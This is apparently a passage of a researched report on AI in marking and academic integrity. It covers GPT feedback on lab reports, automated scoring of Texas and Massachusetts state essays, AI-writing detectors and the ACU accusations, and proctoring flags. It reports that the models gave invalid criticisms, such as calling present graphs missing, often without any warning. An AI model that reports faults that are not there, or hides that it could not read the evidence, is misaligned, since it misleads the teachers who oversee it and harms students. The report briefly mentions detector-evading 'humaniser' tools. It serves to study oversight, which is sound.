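Abreu, Suárez and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in an earlier preprint with the same title, which tested ChatGPT on about 50 reports from the previous year. ChatGPT reported that graphs and tables were missing when they were in the files, and reported errors in formulas that students had written correctly. When the researchers gave it an image of a histogram directly, it described the distribution correctly. In the later study, GPT-5.4 also succeeded when researchers pointed it to a particular equation or figure in a conversation,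 but they tried this in only a few cases and did not change the marks.

Some invalid comments came with a warning, for example that a formula was illegible, while others gave no sign that anything was missing. The study's percentages imply roughly 90 with a warning and 120 without. About four out of five invalid comments on conclusions had no warning. A workflow that sends a teacher only the cases in which the model reports a problem would miss invalid comments without a warning. A small course described in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) used such warnings to select answers for its instructor to mark, but it was not a controlled test of how many mistakes went without a warning.

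### Which parts of a report to delegate

In September 2026, members of the Uruguayan team drew on their experience to propose a three-stage workflow for teachers in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (Abreu, Stari and Martí, 2026). First, the model comments on every report using the rubric. The teacher then looks for comments that are superficial, invalid or based on evidence the model had trouble reading. Finally, the teacher checks those points in the original report, asking the model to look again at a particular graph or equation if necessary, and writes the final feedback.

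The researchers have not tested this workflow, and the teacher's check may be its weak point. They could identify invalid comments because they had the original reports open. Teachers will save little time if they check every comment against the report, but if they check only the comments that look suspicious, they may accept the false criticism about the square root.

Their advice on individual rubric items helps with this, because the teacher can use it to decide where to look even when a comment seems sound. The table lists the advice alongside the results of the study of 57 reports.

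| Rubric item | Correct | Superficial | Invalid | Advice to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 87% | 13% | 0% | Accept after a general look |
| Theory | 89% | 8% | 6% | Check formulas and notation |
| Experimental setup | 84% | 10% | 6% | Check comments about images and diagrams |
| Data analysis | 84% | 5% | 10% | Give priority to calculations, units, graphs and uncertainties |
| Conclusions | 85% | 5% | 11% | Compare with the graphs the report cites |
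| Overall assessment | 81% | 12% | 7% | Use only as a guide |

The theory figures add up to 103%, so at least one must be wrong. "Correct" also describes the comment and its evidence, and does not mean the instructor would have given the same mark. This partly explains why the total marks agreed so poorly even though more than 80% of the comments on every item were correct. Abreu and colleagues add that small differences in strictness accumulate across the rubric.

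Objectives are the safest item to delegate to the AI because the evidence is usually a sentence or two of ordinary text. None of the AI's comments on objectives were invalid, but these comments were only about 9% of the total, compared with about 30% for data analysis. A teacher who follows the advice strictly will still spend most of the marking time on the physics.

Abreu, Stari and Martí also suggest ways to make the other items easier to check. The instructions can require the model to cite a passage from the report for each score and flag any evidence it cannot read. Students can label their graphs clearly and use an equation editor instead of pasting in pictures of formulas. These precautions are sensible, but a model that doesn't recognise a root sign may not detect the problem and so may not flag it.

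### Whether the checking leaves any time saved

In the chemistry exam, there is little time to save on each answer. Sixteen assistants shared the marking of all 459 exams and spent about five hours each, or about 14 seconds per answer. If an assistant needs that long to read the AI's mark, its justification and the student's answer, checking every mark saves no time. The acceptance rule can save time because nobody checks the accepted answers.

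Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimate that marking the 296 exams would cost about $1,225 with AI and human marking of half the answers, compared with $2,250 for assistants alone. They did not time anyone marking this way. The estimate assumes that the answers left for people take an average amount of time to mark, which may be too high or too low, since some are blank and others are difficult. It also leaves out scanning, which cost the equivalent of $1,400 because senior staff did it. Including scanning would make the AI version more expensive than using assistants alone, although many departments already scan their exams for other reasons.

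Other claims of savings depend even more on assumptions. *Edhivo* (2026), a paper by the developers of the marking platform it describes, calculates a saving of more than eight hours for 200 students, even with a human check. It assumes that manual marking takes 5 minutes per student and the check 2.5 minutes, so the saving is 200 times the assumed difference.

Studies that recorded teachers' time are less encouraging, though they concern written feedback, not exam marks. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) found that teaching assistants who received AI drafts gave longer feedback and gave it more often, but found no evidence that they spent less time on it. For submissions that received feedback, they took about 25 seconds longer with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Some said they had to proofread and reword the drafts.

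*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, also found that teaching assistants took about as long to give feedback with AI as without it. Their feedback was fuller and better with AI, which may be worth having even without a time saving. They spent much of their time checking the AI's suggestions one by one.

A large pilot has run into the same difficulty. Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities, is testing AI marking tools with 38 institutions and requires a person to oversee the marking. In Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Tom Moule warns that a busy teacher may glance at the work and the AI's feedback and click "next", but he also asks what the AI is for if the teacher has to review everything carefully. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight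 of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reported that the arrangement may not save academics time in the long run.

Some teachers in the pilot read the student's work and make brief notes before they see the AI's feedback, partly to avoid being swayed by it. The AI then checks the work against the detailed criteria and writes the feedback. The teacher still reads everything, so any time saved has to come from writing less feedback. Moule reports that this approach can save time, but Jisc has not published measured times.

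Even a teacher who checks every item may let the AI's generous judgments through. The assistants in the randomised trial found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly said a student had missed a criterion, but harder to notice when it wrongly said the student had met one. The trial's report therefore suggests making the AI stricter. In the chemistry exam, a stricter model would probably have given fewer undeserved full marks, but it would also have pushed more good answers below the threshold, leaving the assistants more to mark.

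## State essay tests: the machine scores, people re-read a sample

Under the chemistry exam's acceptance rule, nobody would re-mark an answer that passed the threshold. Texas and Massachusetts let a machine score most of the essays in their state tests, but have people score a sample to check its work. These checks did not prevent about 1,400 wrong scores in Massachusetts in 2025. A teacher noticed the problem.

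### How an engine learns to score

Texas tests schoolchildren with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since December 2023, software the state calls an automated scoring engine has scored every written answer in English first, while people still score all the Spanish ones. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), students try out new questions in a field test, teachers agree on model answers for each score, and trained scorers mark other answers by comparison with these. The engine then learns to reproduce the scorers' marks. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state used 3,000 responses for this, all of which had been through two rounds of human scoring.

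The engine measures features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, as well as some related to meaning, and learns which combinations go with which scores. Each reader gives an essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. The state adds two readers' scores, for a maximum of 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions. To imitate this, the engine combines two models, one trained on the first reader's scores and one on the second's.

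According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and language arts tests, the contractor retrained the scoring engine on answers from that spring's test a few days after testing ended, then rescored everything. The retraining data, described in a footnote, consisted mainly of answers on which two human readers had agreed, so the engine had fewer disputed cases to learn from.

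### Which answers people see

In spring 2024, the engine scored 9.69 million answers, including 3.2 million essays. The report's counts show how many then went to a person:

| What happened to the answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Person scored it as part of a random sample | 9.6% |
| Person scored it because the engine's confidence was low | 16.4% |
| Person scored it because the answer or its score was unusual | 2.3% |
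| Engine's score stood | 71.8% |

The readers do not see the engine's score, which protects them from automation bias, and their own score replaces it.

The confidence value comes from a separate statistical model, which predicts whether the engine's score will match a person's. People re-read the tenth of answers with the lowest values. The total share re-read was higher than 10% because the original and retrained engines each produced a lowest tenth. Unlike the chemistry rule, this method can catch marks that are too generous as well as too harsh.

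Low confidence also seems to identify the right answers for people to re-read. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample but only 72.5% of the time when its confidence was low. Those answers were also harder for people to score, with two readers agreeing on 78.9% of them, compared with 84.8% in the random sample.

An answer counts as unusual if, for example, it contains many words absent from the engine's training data, or if the two models' scores for an essay differ by more than a point. Expert scorers read the unusual answers. They gave zero to nearly all the answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, and the report suggests that the state could stop sending those to people.

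The engine gives some answers a zero without anyone reading them: blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, answers mainly in Spanish, repeated text, and essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the test. In 2024 it gave these automatic zeros to about 10% of all essays, or roughly 320,000, and to 15.7% of grade 3 essays.

The random sample appears to leave these essays out. It contained 9.0% of all essays, which is a tenth of those remaining after the automatic zeros, and the same calculation works for grade 3. Most of the zeros are probably correct, but neither the confidence rule nor the random sample would reveal a fault in the copying rule. In its 2023 description, the agency says that people score the answers the engine marks as unusual in this way, which sounds more reassuring.

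### Quadratic weighted kappa

To check the engine, the state compares its scores with people's. The share of exact matches is easy to understand, but it counts a one-point difference and a six-point difference as equally bad. Test companies therefore also use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a form of Cohen's kappa that squares the differences:

QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] / [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)]

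O(i, j) is the share of essays to which the person gave i points and the engine gave j. E(i, j) is the share expected if the same two sets of scores were paired at random. The sums run over all pairs of scores. Perfect agreement again gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose a person and two engines score ten essays from 0 to 3:

| Scorer | Scores for the ten essays |
|---|---|
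| Person | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Engine A | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 |
| Engine B | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 0 |

Engine A differs from the person by one point on two essays, so the average squared difference is 0.2. If we pair each of the person's scores with each of engine A's, the average squared difference is 1.7, so QWK is 1 − 0.2/1.7, or 0.88. Engine B differs on only one essay, but by three points. Its average squared difference is 0.9, compared with 2.1 across all pairings, so its QWK is 0.57.

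Texas requires a QWK of at least 0.70 for each part of an essay's score. In the random sample, all the essay questions passed, with values from 0.81 to 0.92. Even so, the engine and human scorers often disagreed about individual students. For ideas in the grade 10 essay, QWK was 0.87, but the engine matched the human score on just under half the essays and was at least two points away on 12.2%.

### Agreement and correctness

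If the human scorers undervalue an unusual style, an engine trained on their scores probably will too, and QWK will stay high. One former scorer told The Austin Chronicle that he worried about students who write in a flowery way. Texas checks agreement separately for boys and girls, ethnic groups, poorer students and English learners. Nearly all the results met its criteria, but the check compares the engine's scores with human scores, so it would not reveal a bias that people and the engine share.

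On short answers, the engine's scores matched human scores slightly more often than two people's scores matched each other. This does not show that the engine scored better than people, because the report compared its scores with final human scores, some of which an expert had corrected, but compared the two people's original scores with each other.

Rescoring has the same limitation. In a 2024 lawsuit, a group of Texas districts argued that AI scoring had made the STAAR tests less valid, and district officials pointed to many scores that had risen when people re-read the answers. The court ruled against the districts in July 2025. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes the chief justice's opinion that rescoring can show whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

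### What Texas districts found when they asked

Dallas sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores. The year before, it sent more than 4,600, and about 43% came back higher. Alpine, a small district in West Texas, sent 79 tests, and about 37% received higher scores. Districts statewide had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring by late July 2025, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed.

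These rates, 28% and 35% for whole tests, are weak evidence of a fault. Districts choose tests that they think deserve more points, and a rescore cannot lower a mark. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and people gave different scores for ideas to about 46% of essays, and neither was consistently much more generous. If people re-read a random batch of machine-scored essays and kept only the increases, perhaps a fifth of the scores for ideas would go up, even if the engine and the readers were equally reliable.

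The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% went up, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted across Texas also went up. But in the 2024 random sample, the engine and people differed by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays in each part of the score. Districts may have chosen tests carefully, which might explain some of the difference, but the state should have looked for a problem with that year's question or its scoring. The automatic zeros would be worth checking too, though they are unlikely to explain many of the four-point increases, because an eight-word essay would rarely deserve four points.

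An agency official told the Alpine superintendent that people had first scored some of the answers submitted for rescoring, and attributed the changes to the difficulty of judging writing. Publishing separate results for answers first scored by people and those first scored by the engine would help test that explanation.

According to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a district pays $50 for each request that does not raise a score. For Dallas in 2025, that would come to about $176,000. Seven students at one Dallas high school went from failing to passing after the district paid for the requests, but their principal doubted that many parents there would risk the fee.

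A higher score can also change a school's rating. Arlington submitted 4,370 requests, which the first 2025 ratings did not reflect, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 of Arlington's campuses later received higher scores. After the appeal, the Star-Telegram reported that six of them went up a letter grade, including an elementary school that went from F to D.

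In December 2025, Texas began rescoring an essay automatically if the student was within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A new law, House Bill 8, will require such rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, but the state started early (Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). This gives a second reading to the students for whom one point matters most, without anyone having to pay or ask for it. It doesn't help a student whose score is so wrong that it is nowhere near the next level.

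Texas corrected another large set of scores in September 2026. About 27,200 students gained credit after experts reviewed answers of a word, a number or a short phrase, looking for ones that did not fit the original scoring rules. For example, a student who typed "ferst" might now get credit if the correct answer was "first". Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the scoring engine had marked none of these answers. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised scores on about 1.7% of them. Fixed rules can also lead to many scoring errors, and a random sample of essays would not reveal them.

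### The Massachusetts error

The equivalent tests in Massachusetts are the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). In September 2025, the state's education department confirmed that its contractor's scoring system had given wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or roughly one in 540. The department blamed a temporary technical issue. The Boston.com story *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) adds that the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That average is inconsistent with the other figures, because 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district. One or two may have been the number in a typical district, with many more in larger districts.

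Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of the same story, traces the discovery to a teacher in Lowell, who noticed wrong scores in the preliminary results in mid-July. The newsletter ClassCloud identifies her or him as a third-grade teacher at Reilly Elementary. A district administrator re-read three essays. She thought two of the scores were off by one and two points, but the third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. The contractor, Cognia, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others. It had resolved the problem by early August, during the period when districts can report errors in preliminary results.

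People had been checking the engine throughout. Massachusetts DESE's web page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025) states that in grades 3 to 8 the engine scores essays first and trained scorers give 10% of them a second score. If the error fell evenly on those grades and the 10% was a random sample, the scorers would have read about 140 of the wrongly scored essays.

Those 140 would have been easy to overlook among about 75,000 double-scored essays. If the engine and people disagreed about as often as in Texas, their scores would have differed by at least two points on several thousand essays for ordinary reasons. QWK would not have helped much either. Even if all 1,400 scores were wrong by six points, QWK would fall by less than 0.01 if scores were spread like the grade 10 scores for ideas in Texas. A sample that can show whether an engine is accurate on average may be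 of little use for finding a rare fault unless someone investigates the largest disagreements one by one. A zero from the engine and a six from a person should prompt an investigation however high the average agreement is.

Low-confidence routing may also miss such a fault. For example, if a technical problem cuts off an essay before it reaches the engine, the engine might score the fragment with high confidence.

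Unlike a hired scorer, a teacher knows what the student usually writes, so a zero for a capable student stands out, much as an unexpected mark did under the risk rule in the chemistry exam. To check the score, though, the teacher also has to see the essay. Teachers are also more likely to question a low score than one that is too high, so their complaints cannot replace the random sample.

The state cannot safely reuse a question after releasing it, so the Texas Education Agency did not plan to release the December 2023 essays, the first that the engine scored. It made some available after educators asked about the new scoring. For the spring tests that it publishes, Texas gives districts images of the essays. In a presentation, the agency promised to show teachers and parents the questions and students' answers in the tests that will replace STAAR in 2027–28 (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

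### When a person scores first

An engine can also check a person's score. ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, used its e-rater engine this way. A trained reader scored the essay first, and e-rater then scored it independently. If the two scores were close, the reader's score stood. If not, a second person read the essay, and the student received the average of the two human scores.

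A sudden fault in the engine does much less harm under this plan. If the engine wrongly gives an essay zero, the gap between its score and the reader's sends the essay to another reader, and the zero never reaches the student. Comparing the scores can also reveal mistakes by a tired or careless reader. It cannot reveal an error that the engine and the reader share, since their scores will then be close.

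ETS later gave e-rater more influence. A person still reads every essay, but under the revised rules the student receives the average of the human score and e-rater's when the two are close. E-rater can therefore shift a score slightly even when nothing prompts a second reading.

The GRE plan needs at least one human reading per essay, which is expensive for a state. Texas officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In 2024, people scored 29.2% of the Texas essays, and most of these had two readers, so the average was a little over half a human reading per essay.

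Massachusetts uses both approaches. In grade 10, the engine and a person each score every essay, so every faulty zero from the engine would conflict with a human score. In grade 3, an essay has only a one-in-ten chance of a second reading.

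## Suspected cheating: a software flag and a human decision

In Massachusetts, a second scorer could judge an essay without knowing the engine's score, because everything the score depended on was on the page. When software reports that AI wrote a student's essay, the teacher can read every word and still not know who wrote it. Anyone who watches a recording of an online exam can see what the student did, but one monitoring company found that staff had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged.

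### What the teacher sees

An AI-writing detector is a model trained to detect wording patterns that are more common in AI text than in human text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimates how likely a text is to be human-written, AI-written or a mixture, then labels it with the most likely category and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Its competitor Pangram scores each segment of a text and then labels the whole text.

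Many universities have used a detector from Turnitin, which already supplied their software for finding copied text. The detector gives the percentage of an essay it classifies as AI-written and highlights the passages. Since July 2024, it has shown only an asterisk and no highlighting for results below 20%, to avoid false positives, according to *Turnitin*, the University of Melbourne's guide to the reports.

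The same university's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that Turnitin flags sentences only when their scores reach a 98% confidence threshold. The chance that a flagged student cheated may differ from 98%, because it also depends on how many students cheat, and the software doesn't have that figure. When the university wrote the advice, it was still trying to find out the model's sensitivity and specificity.

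A cytologist who opens a tile in Genius can look at the cell and judge whether it is abnormal without trusting the algorithm. A teacher can't check a highlighted sentence this way, because it reads like something a student could have written. Turnitin's older report on copied text can be checked, because it puts the student's words next to the source. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* lists the lack of such a comparison among the reasons for pausing the new tool.

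Experienced readers can recognise some AI writing, but not reliably. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American public policy school each rated up to 100 essays for how likely they were to be AI-written. GPTZero had classified half of the essays as AI-written. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, well above guessing but far from perfect. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The study scored the officers against GPTZero's labels, so some of their apparent mistakes could have been GPTZero's.

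The officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they believed AI had written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the essays' measured quality and for GPTZero's label. The label made no clear difference to the ratings. A student whose style seems artificial might therefore lose marks without being accused or told why.

A teacher could also run the essay through another detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and half human-written. GPTZero's label differed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and GPTZero labelled human-written. A teacher has good reason for caution when two detectors disagree, and even their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both analyze the same words.

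### What a teacher can check instead

Evidence about who wrote an essay mostly has to come from outside the essay. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student has disclosed, and the student's explanation of the work.

A version history that shows an essay growing over several days, with false starts, deletions and moved paragraphs, is fairly good evidence for the student, although a determined cheat can fake one by retyping an AI essay slowly and making a few corrections. A missing history is much weaker evidence against the student, because some people write by hand, use a program that saves no versions, or finish everything the night before. Drafts help only if the university considers them. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection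 tool* describes an autistic student who received a mark of zero before a complaints body found that the university had not properly considered their planning and preparation. The university then reviewed the case again and found no misconduct.

In an oral examination, the teacher asks the student to explain the argument, define a term or say why they chose a source. This tests whether the student understands the essay, which is often what the teacher most wants to know, but it doesn't establish who wrote it. A student can study an AI-written essay until they can defend it, and an honest student may do badly because they are nervous, are speaking a second language or wrote the essay months ago. Oral examinations also take time. At 15 minutes each, 50 of them would take more than 12 hours.

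Comparing an essay with the student's earlier work can reveal a sudden change in vocabulary or style. Such a change does not prove cheating, because students are supposed to improve and some get help from a tutor or a friend. If the earlier essays were also AI-written, a matching style would wrongly reassure the teacher. Writing from a supervised exam is a safer comparison, but people write differently by hand and under time pressure.

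The essay itself occasionally contains something a teacher can verify. If a cited article doesn't exist, a library search will show it. A false reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the text around it, but it is a fault the student has to explain either way. Many AI essays contain no false references, so finding none doesn't show that the student wrote the essay.

Error rates are much harder to find for all these checks than for detectors. A university that replaces a detector with interviews may make its procedure fairer, but it should not assume the interviews are accurate.

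### How many flags are wrong

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay and AI wrote 5% of the essays. The detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In the second column of figures, it wrongly flags 4% of the honest ones.

| | 1% false positives | 4% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 40 | 40 |
| AI essays cleared | 10 | 10 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9.5 | 38 |
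| Honest essays cleared | 940.5 | 912 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 19% | 49% |

About one flag in five points to an honest student at the lower rate, and nearly half do at the higher rate. A teacher who acted on every flag would be right in 40 cases at either rate, but couldn't tell from the reports which ones.

If AI wrote only 1% of the essays instead of 5%, more than half of the flags would be wrong even at the 1% false-positive rate. If it wrote half of them, only about one flag in 80 would be wrong. Some places may be closer to the second case. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions from October 2025 to April 2026 contained some AI writing, and that 10% were more than 80% AI-written. These figures come from the detector, so they include its mistakes. They also include work for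 which the teacher allowed AI, where even a correct flag is not evidence of cheating.

Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a student writes 40 honest essays and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 33%. The errors are probably not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once may do so again. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some of them would get several, and a second flag would look like confirmation of the first. The autistic student's university had already flagged another of their essays and later agreed that the student had not used AI.

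### Vendors' claims and independent tests

Turnitin gives each document a score, which is the percentage of the text it reports as AI-written. The company claims that less than 1% of human-written documents wrongly score above 20%. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), it checked this on 800,000 pieces of writing from before GPT. The claim doesn't cover lower scores. *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, a notice to staff at Australian Catholic University, quotes Turnitin as saying it found more false positives among scores between 1% and 20%.

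The makers of GPTZero and Pangram also claim rates below 1%, and independent tests mostly support them for text that people wrote entirely by themselves. The test by Isley and colleagues is the most relevant because it used real applicants' essays. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 application deadline, so almost nobody could have used it for the essays from 2020 to 2022. Karr and colleagues tested the same two detectors on 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human-written texts from a public benchmark.

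| Human-written texts | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays labelled "AI" | 0.1–0.3% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Admissions essays labelled "AI" or "mixed" | 1.0–1.6% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Applicants with at least one essay labelled "AI" | 0.5–1.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Applicants with at least one essay labelled "AI" or "mixed" | 4.7–6.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmark texts | 0% | 0% |

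The ranges for the admissions essays cover the three yearly rates. GPTZero's "AI" rows count only high-confidence labels, while its "mixed" rows include labels of any confidence. The same software can therefore be very safe or rather risky, depending on which labels a university acts on. At the looser setting, Pangram would have flagged about one in eight honest applicants in 2022.

The zero error rates may overstate the detectors' accuracy. A detector that makes no mistakes on 306 texts could still have a true error rate of about 1%. The abstracts and benchmark texts were also public, so the companies may have trained their detectors on some of them.

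Isley and colleagues also found that material other than the student's writing can change a detector's label. Before their main analysis, they removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the files. This changed the label for 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of the total, and 865 of them went from AI to not AI. A teacher who uploads a whole assignment, including the question, may be testing more than the student's own words.

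Second-language writers have been a particular worry since a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues found that detectors were biased against them. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who took the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. That is encouraging, but applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students. The sample was also small, with only 1,580 applicants reporting a language test over six years. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, an error rate of 0.8% would produce about six false flags, too few to rule out a moderate bias.

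Detectors have much more trouble with writing that is partly the student's. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model, to improve the prose of abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this editing as a stand-in for the help that universities permit. That is generous, since the model could rewrite without limit, and a teacher might reasonably object. But a student who did all the research and used AI only to improve the English could get the same flag as one who did none of the work.

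Karr and colleagues then ran the AI texts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Each detector missed at least 96% of the rewritten texts. A careful cheat can avoid detection more easily than a student who openly uses a chatbot to fix a paragraph's grammar. The study did not check whether the humanised abstracts still made sense, so some might have failed for other reasons.

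Pangram flagged 27% of the untouched theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of the chemistry ones. Nobody knows how many of these authors had used AI, so the difference could reflect their use of AI, the detector's errors or both.

None of these three studies tested Turnitin's detector. ACU tried it soon after its release and told staff, without giving numbers, that false positives seemed relatively rare and less common than missed AI text (ACU, 2023). In the same notice, ACU told staff not to use the score as the only evidence for an allegation.

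### Australian Catholic University

In 2024, ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct, about 90% of them concerning AI. These figures come from internal documents seen by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, and reported by Bergin (2025) in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but didn't give her own total. She said that about a quarter of all referrals were dismissed after investigation, and that roughly half of the confirmed breaches involved unauthorised or undisclosed AI.

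The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of referrals concerned AI, at most 10% could have become confirmed breaches of other kinds. AI could then make up half of the confirmed breaches only if no more than 20% of referrals led to a confirmed breach. Since a quarter were dismissed, over half must have ended some other way or remained open. That is possible, because ACU can record "poor academic practice", which it doesn't count as a breach. If over half didn't end some other way or remain open, the 90% figure must be too high.

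A quarter of 6,000 would be 1,500 dismissed cases. That total is not the number of honest students the detector flagged, because some referrals did not concern AI and a guilty student's case can also be dismissed for lack of evidence. ACU would not tell the ABC how many students it had wrongly accused.

ACU's written rules were sensible. The university told staff in a notice that the detector could not be the sole evidence and that the integrity team would dismiss cases without other signs of AI use. Broadley said the university did dismiss such cases immediately, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicated that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

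The list of other signs may help explain how both accounts could be partly true. ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters*, last updated in February 2024, listed fabricated references, which a lecturer can check. It also listed correct grammar, fewer typing errors, bland expression and better writing than usual for the student. A lecturer who has just seen a high score can find some of these in almost any decent essay. A referral could then meet the rule without any evidence independent of the student's style, but nobody has published how many referrals did so.

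Students had a harder time producing evidence. The ABC saw emails in which integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. Broadley said the university no longer does this. One paramedic student, whose essay the detector had marked as 84% AI-written, handed over dozens of pages. When he asked the university for its other evidence, it sent him his own essay again, without the highlighting.

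The investigations also took a long time. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate position. The university told another student that ten weeks was within the permitted time, citing the number of referrals and a lack of staff. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely, said the university regretted the effect on some students, and pointed to significant improvements over the previous year.

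These are a few students' stories, and journalists tend to hear from people who feel badly treated. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports on a study in which more than half of 22 accused students had experienced extremely severe anxiety. The students had volunteered for the study, and their cases did not necessarily involve AI.

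ACU (2025) announced on 12 March that it would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March. According to *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the consultancy CAQA, the reasons included doubts about the tool's reliability, missed AI text, students' inability to see how the tool worked, and its failure to distinguish light help from an essay written entirely by AI. The ABC reported that ACU had known of problems with the tool for more than a year.

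Turning off the detector did not end the accusations. Lecturers can still refer a student on other evidence, and in September 2025 a student complained online that someone had accused them of using AI to write down a patient's heart rate. Lecturers now depend more on their own judgment of what AI writing looks like, which may be less accurate than the detector.

### Exam recordings that nobody watched

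Remote proctoring software monitors a student through a webcam during a test at home. According to Inside Higher Ed, the software may flag behaviour such as leaving the seat, looking away from the screen or talking aloud. Unlike an essay detector, it marks a moment in a video that an instructor can check. If it flags an unusual noise and the recording shows a barking dog, the instructor can dismiss the flag in seconds.

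ProctorU, an American proctoring company, used to sell a cheap package that sent the software's reports of suspected cheating straight to instructors. The company's staff did not check the reports first, and instructors had to agree to check them themselves. In May 2021, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling monitoring by AI alone. Higher Ed Dive gives the company's three reasons: customers did not consistently review the flagged sessions, the technology created more chances to implicate students unfairly, and it added to instructors' workload.

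Faculty or administrators had reviewed only about 11% of the flagged sessions, according to eCampus News (2021). A company article in Times Higher Education instead gives 11% as a share of the sessions the company had recorded, which would be a different measure. The often-quoted University of Iowa figure of 14% is similarly unclear. eCampus News reports that faculty reviewed 14% of sessions, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that 14% of faculty members analysed the results they had received from Proctorio, another proctoring product. In either version, most flags probably went unchecked.

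The outcome for students in those unchecked sessions is less certain. EFF argues that many were punished on the basis of automated allegations alone. Some may have been, but a low review rate doesn't show it, because a busy instructor can also ignore a flag. If most flags are ignored, the workflow catches very little cheating, and students who cheated escape punishment along with those flagged for something innocent, such as a barking dog. Without a record of what instructors did after each flag, nobody can tell whether they more often punished students without checking or missed real cheating.

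The company had a commercial interest in its conclusion because it also sold live monitoring by trained people. But the figures reflected badly on a product it had been selling, which makes them more believable. The company's statement, Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI*, also cites guidance from two testing organisations. They accept recording an exam and reviewing it later for less secure tests, provided that people review all the videos and have detailed instructions on what to look for.

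ProctorU planned to move its customers to human proctors, but its decision did not bind other companies. No comparable figures on reviewing seem to have been published since 2021, so it is unclear whether instructors who still receive automated reports now check more of them. A university could easily find out by counting how many flagged recordings in its own system anyone has opened.

### Using a flag to start a conversation

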